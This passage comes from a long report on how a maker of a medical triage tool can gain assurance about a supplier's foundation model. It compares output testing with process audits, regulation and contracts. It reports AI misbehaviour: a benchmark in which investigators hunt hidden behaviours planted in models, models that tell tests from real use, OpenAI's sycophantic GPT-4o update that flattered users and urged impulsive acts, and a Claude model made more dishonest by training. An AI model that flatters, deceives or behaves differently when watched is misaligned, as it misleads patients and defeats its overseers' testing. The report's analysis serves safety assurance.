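| Chat, plus a second model that sends many varied prompts in unusual formats (three versions) | 51.6% to 58.0% |

Tools that read or altered the model's internal calculations helped noticeably only on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the harder groups they made little difference or did harm, partly because the investigator followed false leads from them. On the hardest group, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

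These results don't support a demand for process records, because the investigator never had any. They don't give much support to a demand for the weights either, at least with present tools, because the best methods examined only outputs. An integrator might still need more than ordinary access to use those methods, because they involve sending the model text outside the normal chat format. This is easy with downloaded weights, but a hosted service may not allow it.

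The success rates may soon be out of date, since a stronger investigator would probably use the same tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect investigators to get better at using good tools. They also warn that behaviours researchers deliberately add to a model may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. An investigator also cannot assume that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in real use, because models can sometimes tell the two apart.

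The maker of the triage tool has an easier job than the AuditBench investigator because it already knows which faults it fears, while the investigator had to work out what was wrong from almost unlimited possibilities. For the model that agreed with users even when they were wrong, the investigator identified the behaviour in 17 of 64 attempts with ordinary chat, and in 41 with the results of the long test conversations. The maker of the triage tool could test for this behaviour without having to identify it first. It could write 500 conversations in which a patient with chest pain insists that nothing is wrong, and count how often the tool agrees.

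### Hidden faults and plain errors

Nobody has published a rate for hidden faults in commercial models, and few cases are known. Plain errors are common and easy to document. By reading models' answers, outside researchers found the missed asthma attacks, the weak advice about sudden headaches and the fall in accuracy when multiple-choice options are removed.

*When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that, in questions based on common drugs and their brand names, language models did not reliably resist illogical requests, including requests to write medical misinformation, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the flaw. A patient might tell the triage tool that her pain can't be coming from her heart because an antacid helped, and ask it to confirm that she can stay at home. A model could pass an exam question on this point and still agree with her. The tool's maker could find this fault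 in an afternoon of testing, without the supplier's help. Training records might explain the fault, but they would be a slow way to find it.

For a new product, then, testing outputs will probably find most of the faults that would hurt patients, provided that the tests resemble real use and go well beyond the standard exams. Testing alone becomes less adequate as the target gets stricter. A hidden fault that affects 1 emergency in 50,000 adds almost nothing to the total if the maker wants to show fewer than 1 miss in 200. But if the target is fewer than 1 in 100,000, that fault alone would cause twice as many misses as allowed, and the maker would need 300,000 test cases without a miss to support the claim by testing alone. By then it would have fixed most of the plain errors, and information about how the supplier built the model would be much more useful.

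## Does a well-run process yield a safe model?

Knowing how a supplier built a model helps a device maker only if suppliers' working methods affect how their models behave, and only if an outsider can find out what those methods really are. People who favour process assurance tend to combine three claims:

- A bad process predicts trouble.
- A good process predicts safety.
- An audit can tell a good process from a bad one.

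A supplier that keeps no list of known faults will probably repeat some of them, so a bad process is a warning about the model. But a good process doesn't guarantee a safe model, because even a supplier with an excellent list may miss a fault that nobody thought to look for. And if both suppliers show an auditor the same well-written procedure for handling faults, the auditor may not notice that only one follows it.

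If the claim about bad processes were the only true one, the maker of the triage tool could reject a supplier for sloppy work, but would still have to do just as much testing when a supplier's work looked good.

### Software for a transport plane

Aircraft makers have followed detailed guidelines for developing software since the 1980s. The 1992 version, DO-178B, has five levels. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level E is for software whose failure would not affect the aircraft's operation.

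The main difference between levels A and B is in the testing. Suppose a program raises an alarm if a patient has chest pain and is over 40. At level B, the developers need one test that raises the alarm and one that doesn't. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the result by itself, so they need tests for a patient over 40 with chest pain, one over 40 without it, and one under 40 with it. For rules with many conditions, this takes a lot of work.

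In 2003, Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ reported in the US defence software journal CrossTalk that the extra work required for level A code seemed to make no difference. Analysts had examined military aircraft software with static analysis, which checks code without running it, and found no significant difference between the anomaly rates of level A and level B code.

This comparison is weaker evidence against process assurance than it looks. German gave no separate figures for the two levels, so readers can't check it from the article. It also compares only the two strictest levels with each other, so it can't show whether either is better than having no guidelines at all.

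Daniels (2019), who led one of the teams that analysed the code, raises a more serious objection in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. Daniels identifies the aircraft as the C-130J, a military transport plane, and calls QinetiQ's analysis flawed. Because of time pressure, the teams had to examine most of the code before its developers had finished testing it. If the main difference between the levels is how thoroughly developers test, that difference could hardly have affected code they hadn't finished testing. The result is therefore not evidence for or against the stricter process.

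German's figures for programming languages are more informative. The worst program, written in C, had 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines. Programs in Ada, a language often used for critical systems, averaged 25, and those in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for mathematical checking, averaged 4. About 1% of anomalies had safety implications. German put the safety-critical software on a typical military aircraft at about 500,000 lines. At the Ada rate, that software would contain 12,500 anomalies, of which about 125 might affect safety. At the SPARK rate, about 20 might affect safety.

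The choice of language is part of the development process, so these figures suggest that some working methods matter a great deal. They don't prove it, because different teams wrote the programs for different purposes, and a team that chooses SPARK is probably careful in other ways too. Daniels, who analysed the worst C program, recalls that its design didn't match its requirements and its code didn't match its design. That supports the claim that a bad process predicts trouble, though the analysts presumably counted those mismatches among the anomalies.

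### The safety record of airliners

Supporters of DO-178B can point to the safety record in service. *Software for Dependable Systems* (US National Research Council, 2007) notes that many people credit the certification process, and the culture around it, with an excellent record. At that time, investigators had implicated software in only a handful of incidents.

The council agreed that aviation software had done well compared with software in other fields, such as medical devices, but didn't take this as evidence that every part of DO-178B was necessary or worth its cost. Aircraft makers around the world follow the guidelines, so there is no comparable fleet of airliners whose makers ignored them.

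In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) thinks the guidelines for certifying aircraft software seem effective, but suggests that the industry's safety culture, experience and conservatism may account for some of their success. A new industry could copy the guidelines in a year, but acquiring the experience would take much longer. Developers of foundation models release new versions every few months and have little of that conservatism.

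The record has also worsened since 2007. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two fatal accidents. Hampton and Daniels, in *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?*, blame failures in design, maintenance, operation and regulation. An established manufacturer working under a respected certification system had still produced an unsafe aircraft.

Most dangerous software errors begin before anyone writes code. The National Research Council cites a study of fatal accidents in which ordinary coding bugs accounted for only 3% of the failures caused by developers' mistakes. Mistakes in working out what the software should do are much more common. A process that carefully checks code against its requirements will reproduce any error in them.

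This is a bigger problem for the supplier of a general-purpose model, which has no complete set of requirements to check the model against. The supplier might follow its process perfectly and still produce a model whose calm tone falsely reassures patients.

### What the National Academies concluded

The National Research Council found "no established universal correlation between process and dependability". In its view, following a good process isn't in itself evidence that a product is dependable. But it also said developers without elementary practices, such as version control and systematic defect tracking, should not count as sources of dependable software.

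It gave process the narrower role of making other evidence believable. Suppose the triage supplier reports that its model recognised 980 of 1,000 emergencies. If the supplier can't show which version it tested, who marked the answers or whether it discarded an earlier run with a worse result, the device maker has little reason to believe the figure. Good records would make the figure credible, but the evidence of safety would still come from the 1,000 tests.

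The National Research Council wanted developers to present their direct evidence in a "dependability case", an argument for why a system has the properties that safety depends on. The case would state its assumptions about the system's surroundings and would usually combine tests with analysis of the code. As a rule of thumb, the council thought reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to build. That would suit a small integrator if the supplier had built a case.

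The council also thought that testing and process were insufficient even together, and it relied on analysis to fill the gap. Assessors can analyse the code in a nuclear instrument but not a language model's advice about chest pain. A device maker that follows the council's reasoning therefore lacks one of its main kinds of evidence, and more paperwork from the supplier can't replace it. The device maker could still analyse ordinary code around the model, such as the fixed rules in the redesigned triage tool, which is another reason to use that code for the dangerous decisions.

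### Two versions of Windows with the same certificate

The same report contains a comparison with the Common Criteria, an international computer security scheme under which independent evaluators examine a product's security features, design documents and tests. Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated at the highest level that commercial products usually seek. The evaluation cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after the product's release.

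Microsoft changed how its programmers worked for its next server version, Windows Server 2003. They considered how someone might attack the system and used automated tools to look for dangerous code. Before anyone had evaluated it, Windows Server 2003 had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities of its certified predecessor. About 18 months later, it passed an evaluation against the same requirements.

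The two products met the same requirements, but one had twice as many serious vulnerabilities as the other. The improved working methods seem to have helped, which supports the claim that process affects safety. The evaluation missed the difference between the products because it focused on security features and documents, while most of the vulnerabilities came from coding errors. The National Research Council adds that suppliers typically hired a contractor to write the documents the evaluators needed, and could often exclude troublesome features from the version being evaluated.

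One of the council's members had taken part in the comparison at Microsoft, and a newer product may improve for several reasons at once. Still, the council found the same pattern more widely. Evaluated products had no fewer vulnerabilities than others, and sometimes had more.

An integrator could make a similar mistake with a foundation model. For example, an auditor might confirm that a supplier has a safety committee, a release checklist and a written policy on training data. These are easier to inspect than the answers raters rewarded, but those answers probably have more effect on what the model tells a patient.

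### Eight visits to an implant factory

The French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed the German certification company TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system, as European law required. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times from 1998 to 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had anyone examine the implants.

In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that didn't meet quality standards. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed in 2012 and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland could have discovered the fraud by reading delivery notes and invoices.

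Courts disagreed about the auditor's responsibility. A French commercial court held TÜV Rheinland liable to victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. The German courts that considered such claims rejected them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the law required an auditor to check.

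The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that auditors had no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They did have a duty to be alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the legal requirements, they had to take every step needed to decide whether its certificate should stand. The court also held that the auditors' work was meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim compensation.

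This arrangement was circular. An auditor had to look more closely once it had evidence of a problem, but a dishonest manufacturer would try to confine that evidence to the invoices and implants, which the auditor had no general duty to examine. The EU has since replaced the directive with its Medical Device Regulation, which makes unannounced audits compulsory.

PIP's real manufacturing process was bad and so were its implants, which fits the claim about bad processes. The case therefore doesn't prove that process doesn't matter, though it is sometimes treated as if it does. The audit failed because it examined a process that the factory wasn't following. Laboratory tests of implants taken from the shelf, or a comparison of purchases with production, could have revealed the silicone.

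A fraud by a small manufacturer may be a poor guide to large AI companies, but an audit can also fail without fraud. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation produces the documents a rule requires without reducing the risk the rule is meant to address. For example, a supplier's staff might believe that raters follow the written instructions when in fact tired raters approve any answer that sounds polite.

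An auditor of the triage model could check this by choosing rated answers at random instead of accepting examples from the supplier. If 5% of ratings broke the instructions, a random sample of 100 would include at least one such rating more than 99% of the time. For the check to work, the supplier would have to allow access to the ratings, and the auditor would have to recognise a rating that broke the instructions.

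### What a weak audit is worth

The quality of the audit matters a great deal, as a simple example shows. Suppose 50 suppliers have a good process and 50 have a bad one, and 10 of the first group and 30 of the second produce an unsafe model. A good process therefore lowers the chance of an unsafe model from 60% to 20%, and a device maker that chose a supplier at random would have a 40% chance of getting one.

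Now suppose that two kinds of audit each pass 45 of the 50 good suppliers but differ in how many bad ones they pass.

| | Thorough audit | Weak audit |
|---|---|---|
| Bad suppliers that pass | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| All suppliers that pass | 50 | 85 |
| Unsafe models among them | 12 | 33 |
| Chance that a supplier that passed has an unsafe model | 24% | 39% |

These figures assume that, among suppliers with processes of the same quality, safe and unsafe models are equally likely to pass. The thorough audit reduces the risk from 40% to 24%, while the weak audit reduces it by only one percentage point. Even a perfect audit would leave a 20% risk, because some good processes produce unsafe models.

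### The FDA's attempt to appraise companies

In 2017 the FDA began testing whether it could judge medical software partly by judging the companies that wrote it. Under its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) programme, the agency would appraise a company's culture and working methods. A company that did well could send the FDA less information about each new product.

The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports on a pilot with nine companies. The FDA identified 250 indicators and metrics, including complaints, defects and how often a company had to withdraw a release. It concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing legal powers.

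Many of the reasons were legal or administrative. US law generally requires a federal agency to get approval before it collects the same information from ten or more organisations, so the FDA limited the pilot to nine. It also limited formal use of the new approach to De Novo applications, a route for new types of device, and received few suitable ones. Any special rules it made through that route would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot. The FDA couldn't require participants to supply extra information, and found it hard to compare what they volunteered. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned the agency early on that it lacked the authority, and who felt vindicated.

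So Pre-Cert was not a scientific test that process assurance failed. But the FDA also found practical limits that new legal powers wouldn't remove. It found that appraisals of companies could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that those reviews were particularly valuable for higher-risk and novel ones. It could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. The triage tool is both novel and high-risk, so it would be among the last products to qualify on an appraisal alone.

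When FDA reviewers tried using appraisals of a company in place of some documents about its product, short summaries raised more questions than they answered. Reviewers needed either a detailed report or a bare statement that the company had passed, which they wouldn't be expected to check. An integrator given a two-page summary of a supplier's audit would probably have the same trouble. The FDA also learned more from figures showing whether a company's methods worked over time than from reading its procedures alone.

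The pilot didn't show whether well-run companies make safer software. The FDA assumed from the start that they do, listing this among its "fundamental premises". The assumption would have been hard to test with nine volunteer companies, few devices and published findings that don't identify individual participants. After five years, the agency still couldn't establish that its appraisals predicted which products would harm patients.

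### An update that passed its checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of a process failing at a foundation model developer. It explains how a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, got through the company's review. This version, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025, flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions.

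| Check | What it covered | What happened with this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | The results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt in use | Some testers thought it seemed slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't an explicit part of the testing |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy |
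| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had several layers of checks, and its published principles for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. Managers chose to rely on encouraging numbers despite the unease of some expert testers.

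The trial with users was weaker evidence than it appeared. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial used the same kind of rating to judge the result. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, training will push the model towards agreement, and the extra agreement will look like an improvement in the trial.

OpenAI thinks the new reward was one of several changes that each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

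By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. A triage tool that received 100 emergencies a day and used the faulty version throughout would have handled about 500 emergencies before the restoration was complete.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let problems such as deception, unreliability and personality block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement rather than a number. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some users opt in to an early trial, and announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but a promise to change a process is weaker evidence than a record of the new process stopping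 a bad release.

The case is evidence against the claim that a good process predicts safety, at least if "good" means having many checks. An auditor with a list of expected activities could have ticked nearly all of them. A more inquisitive auditor might have compared the company's principles with its release tests and noticed that no test measured sycophancy, or read the release record and found the testers' doubts. Either finding would have given the maker of a triage tool a reason to test whether the model agreed with patients who insisted they were fine.

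The process did help after the release. OpenAI noticed the fault within days, had an earlier version ready to restore, and published an explanation. An integrator might reasonably value a supplier's ability to correct faults even if it can't rely on the supplier to prevent them. Anthropic took much longer to correct its serving faults later that year.

One incident can't show how often good processes fail, particularly when the company itself supplied the account, but it wasn't the only one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, ranked Anthropic first among nine developers. Yet Anthropic found after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that training on business skills had made the model more dishonest.

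### The study that nobody has published

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether developers with better practices release safer models. Several studies come close, and they show why such a test would be difficult.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) covers 41 models from 12 developers. Models with similar scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning had different safety scores depending on who made them, so general ability doesn't seem to fully explain how safe a model is. Better safety practices might account for some of the difference, but so might training data, money, or how readily each company teaches its models to refuse. The study didn't measure practices, so it can't separate these explanations.

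*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google in its top group, and suggested explanations based on the companies' priorities and histories. The highest and lowest average scores were 34 points apart, but with only ten evaluations per model, no model differed significantly from the others after correction for multiple comparisons. The explanations are plausible, but the paper did not test them.

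*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares models' scores for governance and transparency with their scores for behaviour. Some models with downloadable weights resisted repeated attacks better than the four models whose developers kept the weights private, while the governance scores followed a different pattern. These results don't show that governance is ineffective, because the survey covers only ten models and 13 of its 70 basic scores are estimates. Its overall safety score also combines behaviour with disclosure, so using that score to test whether companies that disclose more have safer models would be circular.

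Safety is also hard to measure. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) applied five safety benchmarks in different combinations and found that the choice of scoring method affected the results more than the choice of questions. The rankings were unstable in the middle, where a device maker comparing two ordinary suppliers would probably look. Benchmarks can also be too easy. In one of the tests in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, half of the 22 models refused every harmful request, so the test couldn't rank those models against each other.

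There are also few developers to compare. With only 12, the observed correlation between quality of practice and safety would have to be about 0.58 or higher to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a real but moderate effect could easily go undetected. Testing more models from the same 12 companies wouldn't help much, because each company uses many of the same practices for all its models.

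Researchers would also have to find out what the companies actually did, because a comparison based on published policies might mostly measure how well companies write them. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which also cites a study showing that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently.

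A single practice is easier to study than a whole process, because researchers can train two models that differ only in that practice and compare their behaviour. The experiments with false medical information and with innocent-looking datasets did roughly this, and they support the claim that particular kinds of harmful training data cause particular faults. They don't show that a company with a good overall process will avoid all such data.

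This is another reason for the maker of the triage tool to ask its supplier narrow questions about particular practices.

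## Can an integrator obtain evidence about the process and check it?

Suppose the maker of the triage tool asks its supplier whether raters marked the model down for sending patients to hospital. The supplier might answer "no", or email a copy of its instructions to raters. Either response is a claim, which may be true and useful, but the maker would have to trust the supplier that the instructions are genuine and that raters followed them. An auditor could check the claim by picking 100 rated answers at random and reading them.

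An integrator can get a fair number of claims about how a supplier built its model, and European law now entitles the integrator to more. Checking those claims is much harder, and most ways of doing so depend on someone with more money or legal power than a small device maker.

### What suppliers publish

Most large suppliers publish model cards, test results and safety policies, which the maker of the triage tool can read. But suppliers tend to write least about the subjects the maker most needs to understand.

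*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and what happens once people start using a model. They were more willing to publish test results, though often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. They also reported poorly on whether the training data contained test questions.

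The average score of 40 is low, but the fall may overstate how much disclosure declined. The 2025 edition added questions, including some about how developers acquire data, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. These changes could have lowered the average even if every other company had published as much as before.

A high score wouldn't show that a company's account of its training is true, either. The index measures disclosure, and the people who compile it can't inspect the data.

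### What EU law gives to integrators and to authorities

The EU's AI Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". *Article 53*, in the European Commission's official online text as amended in July 2026, requires a supplier to prepare two sets of documents. The first is for the authorities, who can request it, and covers the training process, the testing process and the results. The second is for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

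The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that integrators must receive. Most of it concerns how to use the model, such as its licence and the formats it accepts. Only one item deals with how the supplier made the model, and it covers the type, origin and preparation of the data.

Suppliers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes the European Commission's standard *Model Documentation Form*. Each entry on the form has boxes showing who should receive it. The table groups the main entries by subject.

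| Subject | What integrators receive | What only the authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Supplier, model name, versions, release dates, and any earlier model it is based on | Evidence of authenticity, such as a digital fingerprint of the model's files |
| Design and size | General architecture; number of weights within a broad range | Main design choices and the reasons for them; a more exact number of weights |
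| Inputs and outputs | Types and maximum sizes | Nothing further |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable kinds of product, hardware and software needed | Nothing further |
| Training method | Nothing | Main stages, what the supplier designed the model to optimise for, and why it made its main choices |
| Sources of data | Types of data, and ticked boxes for sources such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data | How the supplier obtained and selected the data, how it annotated them, and which models wrote the synthetic data |
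| Contents of data | Nothing | Amount of data, and main characteristics such as subject, region and language |
| Preparation of data | A general description of steps such as filtering | How the supplier looked for unsuitable sources and for biases |
| Computing | Nothing | Training time, computation and energy |

This division is awkward for the triage tool's maker. It would learn that the supplier used synthetic data but not which model wrote them, which matters because a student model can pick up its teacher's traits even from text unrelated to those traits. It would also get a general description of the filtering, but the form recommends 300 words for this, and the description probably wouldn't mention that pages about pregnancy were lost. Information about what raters rewarded would most naturally go under annotation or training method, which only the authorities can request.

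The omission of the digital fingerprint is particularly odd, because an integrator could use it to check that a downloaded copy contains the right files. Some developers publish fingerprints anyway, but the form doesn't require them to give one to integrators. The form also has no entry for known faults or for test questions in the training data, so even the authorities would have to ask about those separately.

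An integrator can also ask the supplier for information. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to provide further information if an integrator needs it to understand the model's abilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. They should normally reply within 14 days. The question about sending patients to hospital seems to qualify, and the maker of the triage tool need only send an email to ask it. The supplier can still withhold trade secrets, and it initially decides what counts as one.

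Not every supplier has made that promise. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't follow the code still have the legal duty, but must show the Commission that they meet it in some other way.

Two other documents are less useful to the triage tool's maker than they sound. Suppliers must publish a summary of what they trained the model on, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. A publisher might learn from it that a supplier had copied its website, but a device maker looking for 400 exam questions probably wouldn't find them listed.

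The other document is closer to what the device maker needs. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, signatories must describe how they intend a model to behave, including the principles it should follow and the topics it should refuse. This part of the code covers only the most capable models. The description goes into a report for the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, and some companies voluntarily publish a version of the description.

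### Who can check the supplier's documents

The supplier writes all these documents itself, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand records, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the supplier up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July amendments, says the amendments also expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

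These powers give suppliers a good reason not to lie, which makes their claims more believable, but they don't give integrators the results of a check. The authorities must keep what they receive confidential, so if the AI Office examined a supplier's records and was satisfied, the maker of the triage tool might never hear about it. The Act lets integrators complain to the AI Office about a supplier's breach. A small company could complain if its supplier refused to provide any documents, but it would be less likely to succeed with a complaint that a 200-word description of filtering wasn't detailed enough.

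A supplier that releases a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare either set of documents, unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk. It must still publish the summary of training content. An integrator that downloads such a model may therefore have no right to those documents.

### Agreements for high-risk products

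The AI Act has a stronger rule for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that need an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the maker of such a system and the supplier of a model inside it to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. The July amendments added "AI model" to the list of components this rule covers.

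The article doesn't specify what that information is. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, thinks this flexibility may help because products differ so much, but warns that suppliers who find the duty uncertain or excessive may refuse to deal with makers of high-risk products. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the paper appeared, so some of its backers would have to share this information. The warning is still plausible, because a large supplier would lose little by turning away one small device maker.

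The exemption for open-source suppliers is different here. The duty to make an agreement doesn't apply to free and open-source components, except general-purpose models. So a developer that gives its weights away may not have to prepare documents for integrators, but it would need a written agreement with each one that puts the model in a high-risk product. It may not even know who those integrators are. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms, which would help with the wording but wouldn't get the developer to negotiate.

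Another part of the same article comes closer to requiring an anomaly list. It applies when a company takes someone else's AI system, such as a general-purpose chatbot, and gives it a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then share technical documents with the new provider, tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", and allow targeted access for testing. If the triage tool were an adapted chatbot, its maker could use this rule to ask the original provider whether the chatbot loses early details in long conversations.

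The original provider can avoid the whole duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in its terms of use might be enough. The device maker would then have to find another system, or break the terms and get no help.

None of this applies to high-risk products yet. The July amendments postponed the duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, which include medical devices, according to National Law Review. For the other main group of high-risk systems, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients, the date is 2 December 2027. The maker of the triage tool should therefore ask a lawyer which date applies.

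The duties could also shrink before then, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where a product's own safety law protects people equally well.

### Contracts and the right to audit

A device maker doesn't have to wait for the law if its supplier will sign a contract. Hall Render advises companies to review their controls over audit rights, versions, update notices and incident response. Innolitics tells device makers to negotiate fixed versions and notice of changes now. This advice is sensible for a company that can negotiate, but a small one usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

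Standard terms do contain some useful promises. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic promised not to train on business customers' content by default. This partly addresses the device maker's worry about sending its private exam to a hosted model. The promise is a stronger assurance than a statement in a blog post because the device maker could sue if the supplier broke it. But the device maker would first have to discover the breach, and a sudden rise in the model's exam score wouldn't prove one, since the model might have improved for other reasons.

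Some contracts also include a right to audit that is narrower than it sounds. European data protection law, for example, requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to allow audits. The maker of the triage tool could use this right to find out where the supplier stores patients' messages and who can read them, but not how the supplier trained the model two years earlier.

An integrator may have no contract with the model's developer. Schnurr points out that many companies buy access to models through a cloud service, and their agreement is with the cloud company. If the triage tool's maker did that, even a generous audit clause might only let it audit the cloud company, which hosts the model but has never seen the training data. The problem gets worse when a product uses several models or searches the web. The owner of a website that the product uses may not know that the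 product exists.

A small device maker would do better to ask for two or three specific promises than for an audit. It could ask the supplier to report any fault it finds in the model's medical advice, to give notice of new filters as well as new versions, and to state in writing which medical exams were in the training data. The supplier might agree to some of these because they would take little work. Other makers of medical products could ask for the same wording, so that the supplier has one request to consider instead of many.

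### Files that only the FDA reads

American device makers can also use confidential device master files, which the FDA has suggested for off-the-shelf software since 1999. The supplier gives a device maker permission to cite its file, and FDA reviewers can then read the file alongside the device maker's application.

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested a voluntary version for foundation models. According to Hall Render and Innolitics, a file might contain:

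- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- supported uses, known limitations and ways the model fails in healthcare
- results on health benchmarks, including results for different groups of patients
- safety guardrails
- commitments to give notice of updates, and whether audit logs are available.

This list suits the triage tool better than the EU's form does, because it includes faults. It would also save work, since one file from the supplier could cover every device that used the model. A false statement to a US federal agency can be a crime, so a supplier would probably write its file more carefully than its marketing.

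A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The FDA's reviewers would read the file at their desks, and nothing in the accounts of the proposal suggests that they would visit the supplier or search its training data. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering a role for independent third parties, but the tasks it describes (running benchmarks, keeping test data and judging clinical results) are all product assurance.

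Confidentiality can also prevent the device maker from learning about faults that the FDA reviewer knows about. Suppose the supplier's file records that the model tends to miss ectopic pregnancies. The reviewer can read this but the device maker can't, so it can't add the fault to its hazard analysis or write test cases for it. The reviewer could ask how the tool handles severe abdominal pain in women who may be pregnant, and a good device maker would infer the fault from the question, but it would be simpler for the supplier to tell them both.

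The FDA doubts that suppliers will take part. Innolitics quotes it as acknowledging a "limited incentive to disclose" and asking what would make a voluntary file useful. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares the idea to confidential filings by makers of gel capsules for drugs. Capsule makers have a strong reason to file because they need drug companies as customers. But medical devices are probably a small part of a large model supplier's business, and a file listing the model's failures could hurt the supplier in a lawsuit.

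Innolitics thinks suppliers might come to see openness as a way of attracting device makers. There is some precedent in the British nuclear industry, where instrument manufacturers became more willing to be assessed once they found that it helped sales. But those manufacturers sold to industrial customers who would pay for safety, so the suppliers most likely to follow them are those that sell models specifically for healthcare.

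### Certificates and audits

A certificate is the easiest outside check for a small company to use, because someone else has already done the work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, conducts internal audits and corrects its mistakes. An organisation seeking certification hires a certification body, which examines its management system and returns for regular follow-up audits.

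The certificate shows that an independent auditor reviewed how the company manages AI. Issuing it doesn't require testing a model, and the company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. That summer it served degraded answers for weeks, and it later released Claude Opus 4.7 with the side effect from its business training. The certificate doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid such faults, so they don't show that it was wrong. The maker of the triage tool should ask what the certificate covers, and then test the model as much as it would without one.

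Auditors can already use checklists written for model developers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell them to consider training, validation, deployment and updates, as well as the origin of data and the integrity of updates. Many of the questions are about whether the company has suitable procedures and controls. An auditor who checked only those could repeat the mistake made at the PIP implant factory, where nobody checked the product or the invoices.

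The independent audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would go much deeper, at least at the higher of their four levels of assurance. A device maker could not afford to commission such an audit, but it could read the report. The word "audited" could describe any of the four levels, so the device maker should ask which level the auditors worked to before relying on their conclusion.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best overall score was 34%, for Anthropic, and the median was 18%. Some companies scored much higher than that on their commitments to external audit.

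| Company | Outside checks in its policy | Score for external audit |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Annual external audits of whether it follows the policy | 90% |
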